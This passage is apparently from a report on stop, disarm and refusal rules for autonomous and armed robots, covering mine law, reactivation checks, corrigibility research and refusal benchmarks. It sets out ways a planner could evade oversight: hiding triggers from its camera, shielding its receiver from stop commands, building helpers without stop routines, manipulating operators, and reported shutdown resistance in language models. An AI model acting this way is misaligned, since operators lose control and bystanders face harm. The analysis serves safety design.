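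Which risk to accept depends on what happens when the robot is out of action. The airfield can close its runway, so its interceptor should disarm when it loses contact. A warship under missile attack has no comparable alternative, so a defence that shut down whenever the enemy jammed it would be of little use. The Machinery Regulation, which does not cover weapons, favours stopping. It also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, which would presumably include jamming a radio-controlled machine.

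Some drone designers have responded to jamming by depending less on radio. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have flown drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Both have also used drones that can follow a target by camera on the last stretch after losing the link. An operator can still stop a fibre-controlled drone as long as the fibre doesn't break, but can't stop a camera-guided drone that has lost its link. The camera-guided drone therefore needs limits that work without a link, such as a clock, a counter and a geofence.

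### What the law requires of landmines

A mine with no radio link can deactivate only by itself. The technical annex of Amended Protocol II allows no more than 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. It also requires each mine to have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

These figures apply to all anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver from a distance, and to other anti-personnel mines unless they lie in a marked, fenced and monitored area or fall under a narrow exception for short-term use. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures.

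If *q* is the probability that self-destruction fails and *r* is the probability that the back-up then fails too, the share of mines still working is

*q × r ≤ 0.001*

If *q* is at its limit of 0.10, *r* can be at most 0.01, so the back-up may fail in only one of every 100 mines that have failed to self-destruct. This assumes that no further mines self-destruct between day 30 and day 120. A manufacturer whose self-destruction mechanism fails only 1 per cent of the time could use a back-up that fails 10 per cent of the time.

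The probability *r* applies only to mines whose first mechanism failed. Engineers can measure it on any mines if the two failures are independent, but that measurement can be badly misleading if the failures are linked. Suppose self-destruction fails in 100 of 1,000 mines and the back-up fails in 10 of the 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one mine will have both faults. But if five of the ten back-up failures occur among the 100 mines that failed to self-destruct, five mines will still work after 120 days, which is five times the limit.

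A single cause could make both self-destruction and self-deactivation fail. If the self-destruction timer never starts, the mine may draw less current, and a battery that should have died within 120 days may last longer. But relying on the same battery can also help, because a battery that dies early prevents self-destruction but also disables a mine that needs power to explode. The same applies to the interceptor's launcher if it needs power to fire.

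The annex specifies how manufacturers must design and build mines, but it sets no test for whether the mines meet its figures. Mud, cold and years of storage may make mines less reliable in a field than in a laboratory. A direct test of the one-in-1,000 limit would need about 3,000 mines with no failures, by the same calculation as for the interceptor's captures.

A field of mines that meet the limits can still be dangerous. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves, and up to 10 of these may still work. Someone who finds one cannot tell by looking whether it works. The protocol therefore requires the parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain mines after the fighting ends. It also prohibits self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which goes off when somebody tampers with the mine, can still function after the mine has stopped working.

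The UN's December 2025 text on autonomous weapons, which would allow self-deactivation in place of an operator's stop, has no comparable figures. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would be a weak standard for an interceptor that disarms every night, because an airfield with one interceptor could expect a failure about every three years.

### Fourteen rules for a switch

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) proposes switching rules for lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon would switch on only after verifying that an attack complied with the laws of war and its rules of engagement, whereas Arkin's governor blocks attacks that have already been proposed.

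The weapon collects a target's characteristics, such as its position, movement, markings and sound. It combines them into a "codified key", a record that also includes the time, the weapon's remaining fuel and ammunition, and whether the target seems hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined. The key determines which of 14 rules applies. One permits a pre-programmed attack, another invites a human operator to carry it out, and a third forbids it. Others stop an attack when the target surrenders, a ceasefire begins or the key contains an error.

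Two of the rules conflict when the robot can no longer move. Rule 5 disarms the weapon "if mobility fails", or if non-combatants or others who are not hostile capture it. Rule 6 destroys the weapon if mobility fails. When more than one rule is invoked, Musandu's command module treats this as a "Key Clash", cancels any action not yet carried out and waits for another key.

Waiting helps if a temporary sensor error caused the clash. But a broken track will still be broken when the next key arrives, so the same two rules will clash again. The robot could stay there indefinitely without being disarmed or destroyed. If a faulty sensor then briefly registered movement, the next key might invoke an attack rule alone, and the weapon could fire.

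The designer can solve this by putting the reversible action first. The robot disarms as soon as it loses mobility, and destroys itself only if a further condition is met, such as imminent capture with no bystander nearby. The robot must still recognise its captor correctly. Musandu's Rule 7 requires a weapon captured by hostile forces to be destroyed, so a robot that mistook a farmer for a soldier could explode while he was carrying it away.

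The ceasefire rule works with a command centre. In Musandu's example, a robot learns from its time stamps that a ceasefire timetable has come into effect. But a robot that has lost its link to the command centre cannot learn of a ceasefire agreed after its launch. Authorising robots for only a short period would limit how long such a robot could go on fighting.

Musandu sketched the protocol but did not code or test it. A designer could have found the clash before building anything by checking which rules share a trigger.

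### Who may reactivate the robot

OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker. The disappearance of a trigger is therefore not enough evidence that restarting is safe.

Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. The 2006 standard summarised by iTeh Standards also allowed a reset only where the emergency stop was triggered. Under the regulation, a remote supervisor must be able to see an autonomous machine and its working area, including when restarting it.

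The airfield should require somebody to go to the interceptor and turn a physical key. An attacker who controlled the radio link could then disarm the interceptor but not rearm it. The person with the key also needs evidence that matches the cause of the deactivation:

- After an operator's command, the person who gave it should confirm that the reason no longer applies.
- After a lost link, the link should have been stable for several minutes, and the log should account for everything the interceptor did while out of contact.
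- After a position error, staff can place the interceptor on a surveyed mark and compare its estimate with the known coordinates.
- After a sign of tampering, a second person should check the software against the approved version.

The position check is the least conclusive, because buildings may shield a drone on the ground from a false satellite signal that would reach it again at 45 metres. The airfield could first fly the drone unarmed and compare its position reading with the radar's.

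These checks take time, which further helps a jammer. If 30 seconds of jamming grounds the interceptor and restoring it takes 15 minutes, the interceptor is out of action for at least 30 times as long as the jammer transmits. Staff may respond by skipping checks or asking for a way to rearm it by radio. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot accidents, because people who rush to resume work can overlook safety functions or fail to notice where others are standing. A second interceptor on standby would reduce that pressure, unless the same jamming had grounded it too.

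## Whether a goal-seeking robot accepts rules that stop it

Even with a governor and a separate power switch, a planner may find a way round its rule that the designers did not foresee, if that would let it make more captures. It doesn't need anything like a wish to survive to do this. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall an older argument that a machine can't achieve any goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

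### Four tests

A robot accepts its rule if it passes four tests.

| Test | How the interceptor could fail |
|---|---|
| It does not override the rule | It rams an intruder after the governor has locked the launcher |
| It does not avoid triggers by looking away | It approaches from a side where its camera cannot see people |
| It does not cause or prevent triggers for gain | It shields its receiver from the operator's stop command |
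| It passes the rule on to successors and helpers | It directs a second drone that has no stop routine |

Most of the work on this question comes from alignment theory. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible agent to accept correction and shutdown, to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to ensure that any agents it creates are also corrigible. Nayebi (2026) restates these requirements and presents them as a more neutral target than specifying everything people value.

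Soares and colleagues' list doesn't include looking away because their model has a button that people can press, and the agent always observes whether they have pressed it. Many of the airfield's triggers work differently. For example, the interceptor falls back when its own camera shows a person at risk, but the planner decides where the camera points, so it could avoid the trigger by pointing the camera away.

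### How a planner learns to look away

Suppose the planner earns one point per capture. A footpath runs below the place where it usually catches intruders, and somebody is on the path in 10 per cent of encounters. If the interceptor approaches from the east, its camera covers the path. If it approaches from the west, a hangar blocks the camera's view of the path. The software counts only people in the camera's view. A capture with somebody on the path injures that person 1 time in 100.

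| Approach | Captures per 100 encounters | Estimated risk per capture | True risk per capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, path visible | 90 | Near zero | Near zero |
| West, path hidden | 100 | Near zero | 10 in 10,000 |

The robot makes more captures using the western approach because nothing there triggers the fallback. The approach's true risk is ten times the airfield's tolerance, but the log contains no violation because every estimate was below 1 in 10,000. A planner that learns by trial and error can learn to prefer this approach without any concept of a bystander, by repeating whatever preceded the most captures.

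The software's mistake is treating unseen ground as empty. If it instead assumes a 10 per cent chance that somebody is on any stretch of path it can't see, the estimated risk of the western approach is 10 in 10,000 and the governor blocks that approach. The planner then scores nothing from the west and 90 points from the east, so looking raises its score.

This works only if the planner cannot influence the 10 per cent figure. If the software learned the figure from its own camera records, mostly from western approaches, it would estimate that almost nobody uses the path. At an assumed 0.5 per cent, the estimated risk would be 0.5 in 10,000 and the western approach would be permitted again. The operator should therefore set the figure from an independent count of people, or add a condition that the camera must have covered the landing area within the last two seconds.

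The 10-metre limit on position error has the same weakness. If the software has three estimates of the error and lets the planner choose one, the planner can always report the lowest.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives a related example. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers wanted it to bring boxes in.

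A robot can avoid triggering a fallback by behaving more safely, as when an interceptor waits until the path is clear. Avoidance is a problem when it reduces the robot's information about a danger but not the danger itself. An engineer can check for this by comparing the interceptor's chosen approaches with footage from a fixed camera that the planner doesn't control.

### Penalties and hard constraints

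A penalty leaves the rule open to trade, as with the points deducted for crossing the fence. If reviewers discover only some violations, the planner breaks the rule whenever

*gain > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty*

Suppose a capture outside the rule is worth 10 points, the penalty is 100 points, and the airfield's reviewers discover 1 such capture in 20. The expected penalty is only 5 points, so the planner fires. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points raises the expected penalty to 50, but the planner can search for a kind of violation that reviewers discover only 1 time in 200, and the expected penalty is 5 again.

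Soares and colleagues object to penalties, arguing that a penalty for deception leads an agent to search for ways of influencing its programmers that don't match the definition of deception. They consider any program that runs such a search dangerous, even if its designers expect the search to find nothing. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do.

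A hard constraint allows no such trade, so it is better for controlling when the net is fired, because the airfield can state exactly when firing is permitted. But it doesn't remove the robot's incentive to break the rule. The interceptor that approached from the west obeyed every constraint it had. Constraints therefore deal with open overriding, but the objective must be designed to pass the other three tests.

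### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues tried to design an objective that gives an agent no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of its stop button. In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether the button has been pressed, and acts again. The agent has a normal objective *N* and a shutdown objective *S*, which rewards it for stopping properly.

Simply switching from *N* to *S* when somebody presses the button doesn't work. Suppose the interceptor expects three captures if the night runs its course, which count as 3 points, and a proper landing on command counts as 1. There is a 20 per cent chance of a stop command, and shielding the receiver costs 0.1 points in battery charge. Leaving the receiver alone is worth

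*0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6*

and shielding it is worth 2.9, so the planner shields it. If a landing counted as 5 points instead, the planner would gain by provoking the operator into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get itself shut down.

Utility indifference, a technique that they adapt from Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to the shutdown objective:

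*f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]*

Here *a* is the agent's earlier action. The correction makes the agent's expected score after a stop equal to what it would have expected without one. For the interceptor, the correction is 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the night is worth 3 points whether or not the operator presses the button. Shielding the receiver would reduce that to 2.9. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it won't give up any points, however few, to change the probability of a press.

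Because of the same correction, the agent also fails to pass the rule on to other machines. Suppose the interceptor sets up software for a second drone, and including a stop routine lowers the score by 0.1 points. Without the routine, the second drone will keep flying after a stop command, which might score −100 under the shutdown objective. But the correction then rises to 103 and cancels the loss. The planner omits the routine because that scores 3 points, while including it scores 2.9. Soares and colleagues give the example of construction machinery that keeps running after its controller has shut down.

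The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose an agent receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. Before the toss, it builds a small arm that will press the agent's stop button after tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 points after a press, so building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to 10. An interceptor with this objective might rig its stop circuit to trip whenever its net misses. *Human Control* attributes such behavior to the agent pursuing its normal objective as if a shutdown instruction could not occur.

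Later work found further gaps. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a naive version that compensates the agent only once it reaches the button can still give it a reason to avoid the button, or to reuse the button's parts for something else. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that agents whose objectives people can amend may manipulate people into removing barriers to a higher score. An interceptor that could ask for a looser risk tolerance might learn which requests a tired operator approves.

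Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem, but they considered the successor problem harder. They also assumed that somebody could specify a safe shutdown, which they called difficult. Specifying one is manageable for a single drone with a fixed landing routine. The airfield can also avoid the successor problem by not letting the interceptor program or direct other machines.

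### Learning that ignores interruptions

The warehouse robot stayed indoors because it learned from its interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show how to prevent this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of something its surroundings do to it. They call a learning method safely interruptible if, in the long run, the robot behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again.

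Whether a method has this property can depend on one term. Two common methods learn by updating the estimated value of an action towards a target:

*Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

The factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the interceptor reaches a point where continuing is worth 10 and retreating is worth nothing. The operator makes it retreat half the time. Ignoring *γ*, Q-learning values the point at 10, because continuing is still the best action there. Sarsa values it at 5, so if another route is worth 6, it learns to take that route and avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating it with the action its own policy would have chosen.

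The proofs assume a finite number of situations that the robot can reach from one another, and unlimited exploration. They also require that some interruptions fail while the robot is learning, because constant interruption could keep it from exploring. One permitted schedule makes an interruption take effect at each step with probability

*1 − 1/log t*

where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second, a stop signal would still fail at 7 per cent of steps. A button that the operator holds down would soon get through, but nobody should accept this on an armed machine. The airfield can train the planner in simulation and freeze it before use, since the optimal policy remains safely interruptible even if every interruption takes effect.

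Orseau and Armstrong don't resolve how a robot should handle scheduled interruptions, such as one at the same hour every night. A robot should prepare for these, but it won't if it behaves as if nobody will stop it. The airfield's 05:00 limit is a scheduled interruption, and an interceptor that doesn't plan for it may begin a chase at 04:59. They also don't know whether all learning methods, such as those that adjust the policy directly, can be made safely interruptible.

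A deeper objection is that the robot discards evidence that its reward is incomplete. If the operator keeps stopping approaches over the workshop, the reward has most likely left something out. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written the correct reward, so that an interruption gives no information about it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a person's decision to stop the robot as evidence of what that person values. The robot tries to maximise what the person values but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

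Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields

*0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2*

An operator who always knows the true value permits the good actions and stops the bad ones, so deferring yields 6. If the operator errs with probability *e*, either stopping a good action or permitting a bad one, deferring yields

*0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

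| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |

When gains and losses are equal in size, the robot does better by deferring as long as the operator is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person decides rationally, the robot never gains by disabling the off switch. The robot does strictly better by keeping the switch if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If it is certain of the action's value and the person might err, it has no incentive to keep the switch.

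The fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the paper's model people err more often when less is at stake. An operator who errs 5 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 36 per cent of the time when 2 points are. The paper also gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not defer to the child because it has little doubt about its task and the child can't judge its driving.

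An awkward result for the airfield is that the interceptor defers less as it gains experience. With an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time, it defers when its confidence is 0.6 and overrules her when it is 0.95. That would be reasonable if the confidence were justified. But if the software reports 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, the interceptor acts and gets 2 points on average, although deferring would have brought 5. The operator most needs the switch when the robot is overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and that an underconfident one will be ineffective.

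They also acknowledge that in their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition with two others: well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are sufficiently rational. It also cites a finding that a robot with wrong initial assumptions about people can resist correction even within this framework. Soares and colleagues had similarly worried that a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure how, might study which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

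Even with a rational operator, a robot may have reason not to ask permission if the two see different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an assistant to run code that deletes files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks, the person decides by the version alone and will sometimes approve code that doesn't suit it. The paper shows that the assistant can sometimes do better by not asking. At the airfield, the operator may know that an airliner is due while only the interceptor can see the mechanic. The interceptor should send the operator the camera picture with its request, so that she decides with both facts.

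Recent papers have changed what gives the robot an incentive to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the robot learns from rewards when to ask and when to act, so its deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the person's goals. Such a robot is easier to build, but its learned deference may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

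### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about agents that can influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. Five concern consistent preferences and planning. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that meets all six will prevent a press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press.

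Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Suppose such an interceptor can end its night at 01:00 with one capture or, after a battery change, at 05:00 with three. It has no preference between these two options, though it prefers three captures by 05:00 to two by 05:00.

Having no preference between the two nights differs from being indifferent. An indifferent planner would regard them as equally good, so a fourth capture would make it prefer the longer one. A planner with no preference would still have none after a fourth capture, or even a fortieth, because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

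According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 on small grids, where the agents collected coins and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The training rewarded agents for making each length equally likely, as measured by

*neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)*

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47. A separate measure, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

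Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. A neutral interceptor would change its battery on only half of all nights. It would average two captures a night instead of three, yet still be perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, which they acknowledge differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Even if the long night offered 100 captures, the interceptor would still end half its nights at 01:00. The airfield could avoid much of this loss by having staff decide when to change batteries, so that the planner has no influence over the length of an ordinary night.

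However, incomplete preferences don't stop the interceptor from looking away. Approaching from the east can take as long as approaching from the west, and when two flights are equally long, the planner still prefers the one with more captures.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem applies to the situation that matters. His dog drops things when he tells it to, even things it would rather eat if nobody had asked. A request to shut down can likewise change what an agent believes will happen if it carries on, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not treat obeying and resisting as equivalent. Researchers have reported that some language models resist shutdown, but Thorstad considers the evidence limited and notes that clearer instructions have removed the resistance in some cases.

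His reply is less reassuring for a narrow planner that counts captures, because nothing in its objective represents anyone's wishes. But such a planner may also be unable to plan to tamper with its receiver. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to stop with a button, and that the problem arises only with agents that can plan around it. For the interceptor, learning to approach from the west is therefore a more immediate danger than sabotaging its receiver.

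Thorstad also examines an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that training did not cover. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any objective that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of those objectives favour staying on. Thorstad replies that trained systems do apply what they learned to similar cases, but he supports including more shutdown requests in training. The airfield could simulate stop commands during chases, carries and landings in all weathers, so that fewer real commands come in situations that training did not cover.

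### Obeying orders to stop, refusing orders to engage

An operator could adopt an asymmetric rule, under which the robot obeys every order to stop but refuses any order to engage outside its limits. The argument for it rests on what each mistake costs. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 10 points, and carrying on when the robot should have stopped costs 1,000. If *q* is the probability that a stop order is mistaken, ignoring it pays only when

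*1,000 × (1 − q) < 10 × q*

or when *q* exceeds 99 per cent. With the same costs, the robot should obey an order to engage outside the rule only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the order is right. Few estimators are reliable at that level, so a fixed rule is safer than letting the robot judge each order. Like the physical key for rearming, it also protects against forged radio orders, which could ground the interceptor but not make it fire at a forbidden target.

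Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when the interceptor is carrying a drone above a mechanic. Soares and colleagues mention heavy machinery that endangers people nearby if it halts immediately. The robot therefore has to stop in a controlled way, and the fallback controller should carry out the stop, because a planner that could choose how to stop might do so very slowly.

The harm each kind of error would do can also change. If an airliner is about to land, a missed capture may do as much harm as a wrongful one, and the operator may have this information when the robot does not. An interceptor that rejects her order to engage then causes the harm. She needs a way to amend the rule, preferably with a second person's approval, as Arkin's governor required. The amendment should take effect before the next engagement, so that nobody can improvise a rule change during a chase.

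The last difficulty is that arguments for letting a robot refuse orders to engage also apply to orders to stop. *SayDo* (2026) calls it well established in research on human-robot interaction that robots should sometimes reject directives, and cites formal analyses suggesting that disobedience can help when a robot knows more than its operator. But the operator usually can't verify that the robot knows more, and a robot with a faulty camera will report the same confidence. The case for letting robots refuse orders to engage but not orders to stop is therefore good when the robot can reach a safe state, and weaker when someone's life depends on the robot at that moment.

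### How reliably robots refuse

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a benchmark for refusal. A simulated robot receives commands, some of them risky, together with a noisy estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways, propose an alternative, or ask for clarification, which halves the noise. The simulation also tracks how much the person trusts the robot, based partly on a survey in which 54 people rated responses to ten risky requests. On a trust scale of 1 to 7, compliance averaged 2.84, refusals that expressed concern averaged 6.11, and refusals that offered a safer alternative averaged 6.20.

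Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four versions of the same learning method and tested them first with familiar simulated people, then under stress, with new ones and added disturbances. One version used a mask, a hard constraint that removes compliance from the options when risk is high. Another, called Lagrangian, used a penalty that training adjusts to keep violations within a set limit.

| Version | Harmful compliance, familiar | Harmful compliance, stress | Refusals per episode, stress |
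|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 1.7% | 9.9% | 27.9 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 25.5 |
| Mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| Penalty | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.1 |

According to the abstract, masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but these results show only a small reduction. A likely reason is that a mask can block only what the robot recognises as risky. The mask did better than the penalty, but the margin was too small to support a firm conclusion. With the mask, the robot refused 15.6 times per episode with familiar people and twice as often under stress.

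The percentages understate how often the robots obeyed risky commands, because the measure counts only commands that led to harm. A robot that obeyed everything scored 70.2 per cent, so about three in ten risky commands did no harm. For the version with no safety method, removing the options to clarify and to propose alternatives raised harmful compliance from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent. This supports letting the interceptor ask, as well as fire or refuse.

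The benchmark has no physical robot, and most survey respondents were 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine. *CATWAY* (2026) adds that it is a numeric simulation without language, so the robot never has to work out from a sentence that a command is dangerous.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that language models refused 73 to 84 per cent of unsafe requests in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 76 and 100 per cent of the requests in text, but refused in none of their 201 physical trials. The models had the same list of objects in both settings, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. An operator who relies on a robot to refuse forbidden engagements should therefore put the refusal in the governor and test it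 with the launcher connected.

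## Rules written in ordinary language for robots run by language models

Language models can plan a robot's actions from written instructions, so an operator can now state a rule in plain English. The model can respond to the clause "nothing milder would do", which the airfield's governor could only treat as a placeholder. But it can also misapply clauses that a few lines of code would apply correctly every time, such as the limit of three engagements a night.

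### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, splits the job between two models in the robot system it released on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a planning model that breaks a task into steps and a vision-language-action model that converts images and words into motor control. Together they run a loop:

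1. The operator gives an instruction, and cameras send video to the planning model.
2. The planning model works out the next step and requests it in words, such as "pick up the watering can".
3. The vision-language-action model combines this request with the latest images and produces movement commands, then repeats this with new images as the robot moves.
4. The planning model watches the video to judge whether the step has succeeded, then repeats it or moves on.

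*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can also give the planning model other tools, which are functions it can call by name. An interceptor's tools might be "send warning", "follow" and "fire net". Software can easily check a tool call because the call names the action. If a vision-language-action model flew the interceptor directly, it would issue motor commands, which don't name the action. A check on "fire net" would not stop the interceptor from ramming its target, and the software would have to predict the collision from the two flight paths.

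### Where a written rule can enter

The simplest place to put a rule is the prompt, the text that a model receives with every request. The operator can change the rule in seconds, but the model reads it alongside everything else in the prompt, including any misleading text that the robot's camera picks up.

Developers can also train a model on the rule. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of principles, and the results become training data. This suits lasting principles better than hours set for a single night, because an airfield would have to retrain its model to change the stopping time from 05:00 to 04:00.

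A second model can judge whether a proposed action breaks the rule. This judge can catch the planner's mistakes, but if the two models are similar, they may make the same mistake. Finally, a gate made of ordinary code can check each action before it reaches the actuators, as the airfield's governor does.

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers add to a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write such rules:

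1. They took pictures from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in.
3. The model invented contexts for the new picture and wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
4. The model also wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

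Software merged thousands of rules into one constitution, adding a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and the rule raised no ethical conflict. To amend a rule, a model generated a situation in which the rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to cover that situation, and repeated the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

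An amendment like this is risky for an armed robot because it turns a limit into a trade-off. If a model could add "unless this prevents greater harm" to the airfield's limit of 1 in 10,000, the robot could exceed that limit whenever the model predicted that doing so would prevent greater harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark scores a model by the share of its answers that agree with human labels. It contains nearly three million instructions, drawn from altered pictures, American hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. Most are for training. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of those. The model answers whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it.

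Sermanet and colleagues also ran a test with reversed values, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still to follow its constitution strictly. Scores for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro included the following:

| Rules in the prompt | Characters | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
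| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main reported result, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two tests. In the normal test, the longest constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and a two-line rule did slightly better. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable.

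The long constitution's advantage appears when the model's values are reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules leave less to the model's own sense of good and bad. A model can apply their example, a rule against leaving a fenced area, whatever its values. Ordinary code can also apply this rule without a model.

Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the average score of the Three Laws by more than seven points. An operator would therefore have to retest a constitution after every amendment. Sermanet and colleagues also want people to review constitutions before use, and say that their own are for research, not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

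In a live video test, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its constitution protected fragile items. An interceptor that applied its rule this literally might fail to net any drone, since drones are also fragile.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a judge, giving it seven dangerous driving commands that an earlier attack had elicited from another model. With the best prompts, one of which included no constitution, the judge caught all seven. Several other set-ups caught only five. Because every command was dangerous, a judge that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure how often such a judge would block a legitimate action.

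### Rules drawn from science fiction

Science fiction has many dilemmas about obedience and self-preservation, which are rare in everyday pictures. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 entries, including films, novels, television series and 95 scientific books. For each important decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers.

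The model worked from memory, so some of its descriptions are wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet attacks humanity to save the planet, whereas in the original it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that these errors don't matter, because an invented dilemma can be as hard as one recalled accurately.

The size of the human-labelled part matters more, because it has only 264 answers to 51 questions, and an answer counts only if its judges agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent for a model without a constitution and 95.8 per cent for a model with one. When the prompt reversed the model's values, the constitution raised the model's score from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent.

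The contrast with fiction is weak evidence about real robots, since writers often need a machine to behave badly for the plot. Leaving out answers people disagreed on also removes many of the ambiguous cases where an operator would most need to know what the model will do.

Science fiction also influences the rules themselves. A rule generated from the play *R.U.R.* reads: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues give it as an example of a bias towards conflict, which their amendments are meant to reduce. An interceptor with this line in its prompt could treat it as permission to attack people to protect itself, even though the airfield never authorised such attacks.

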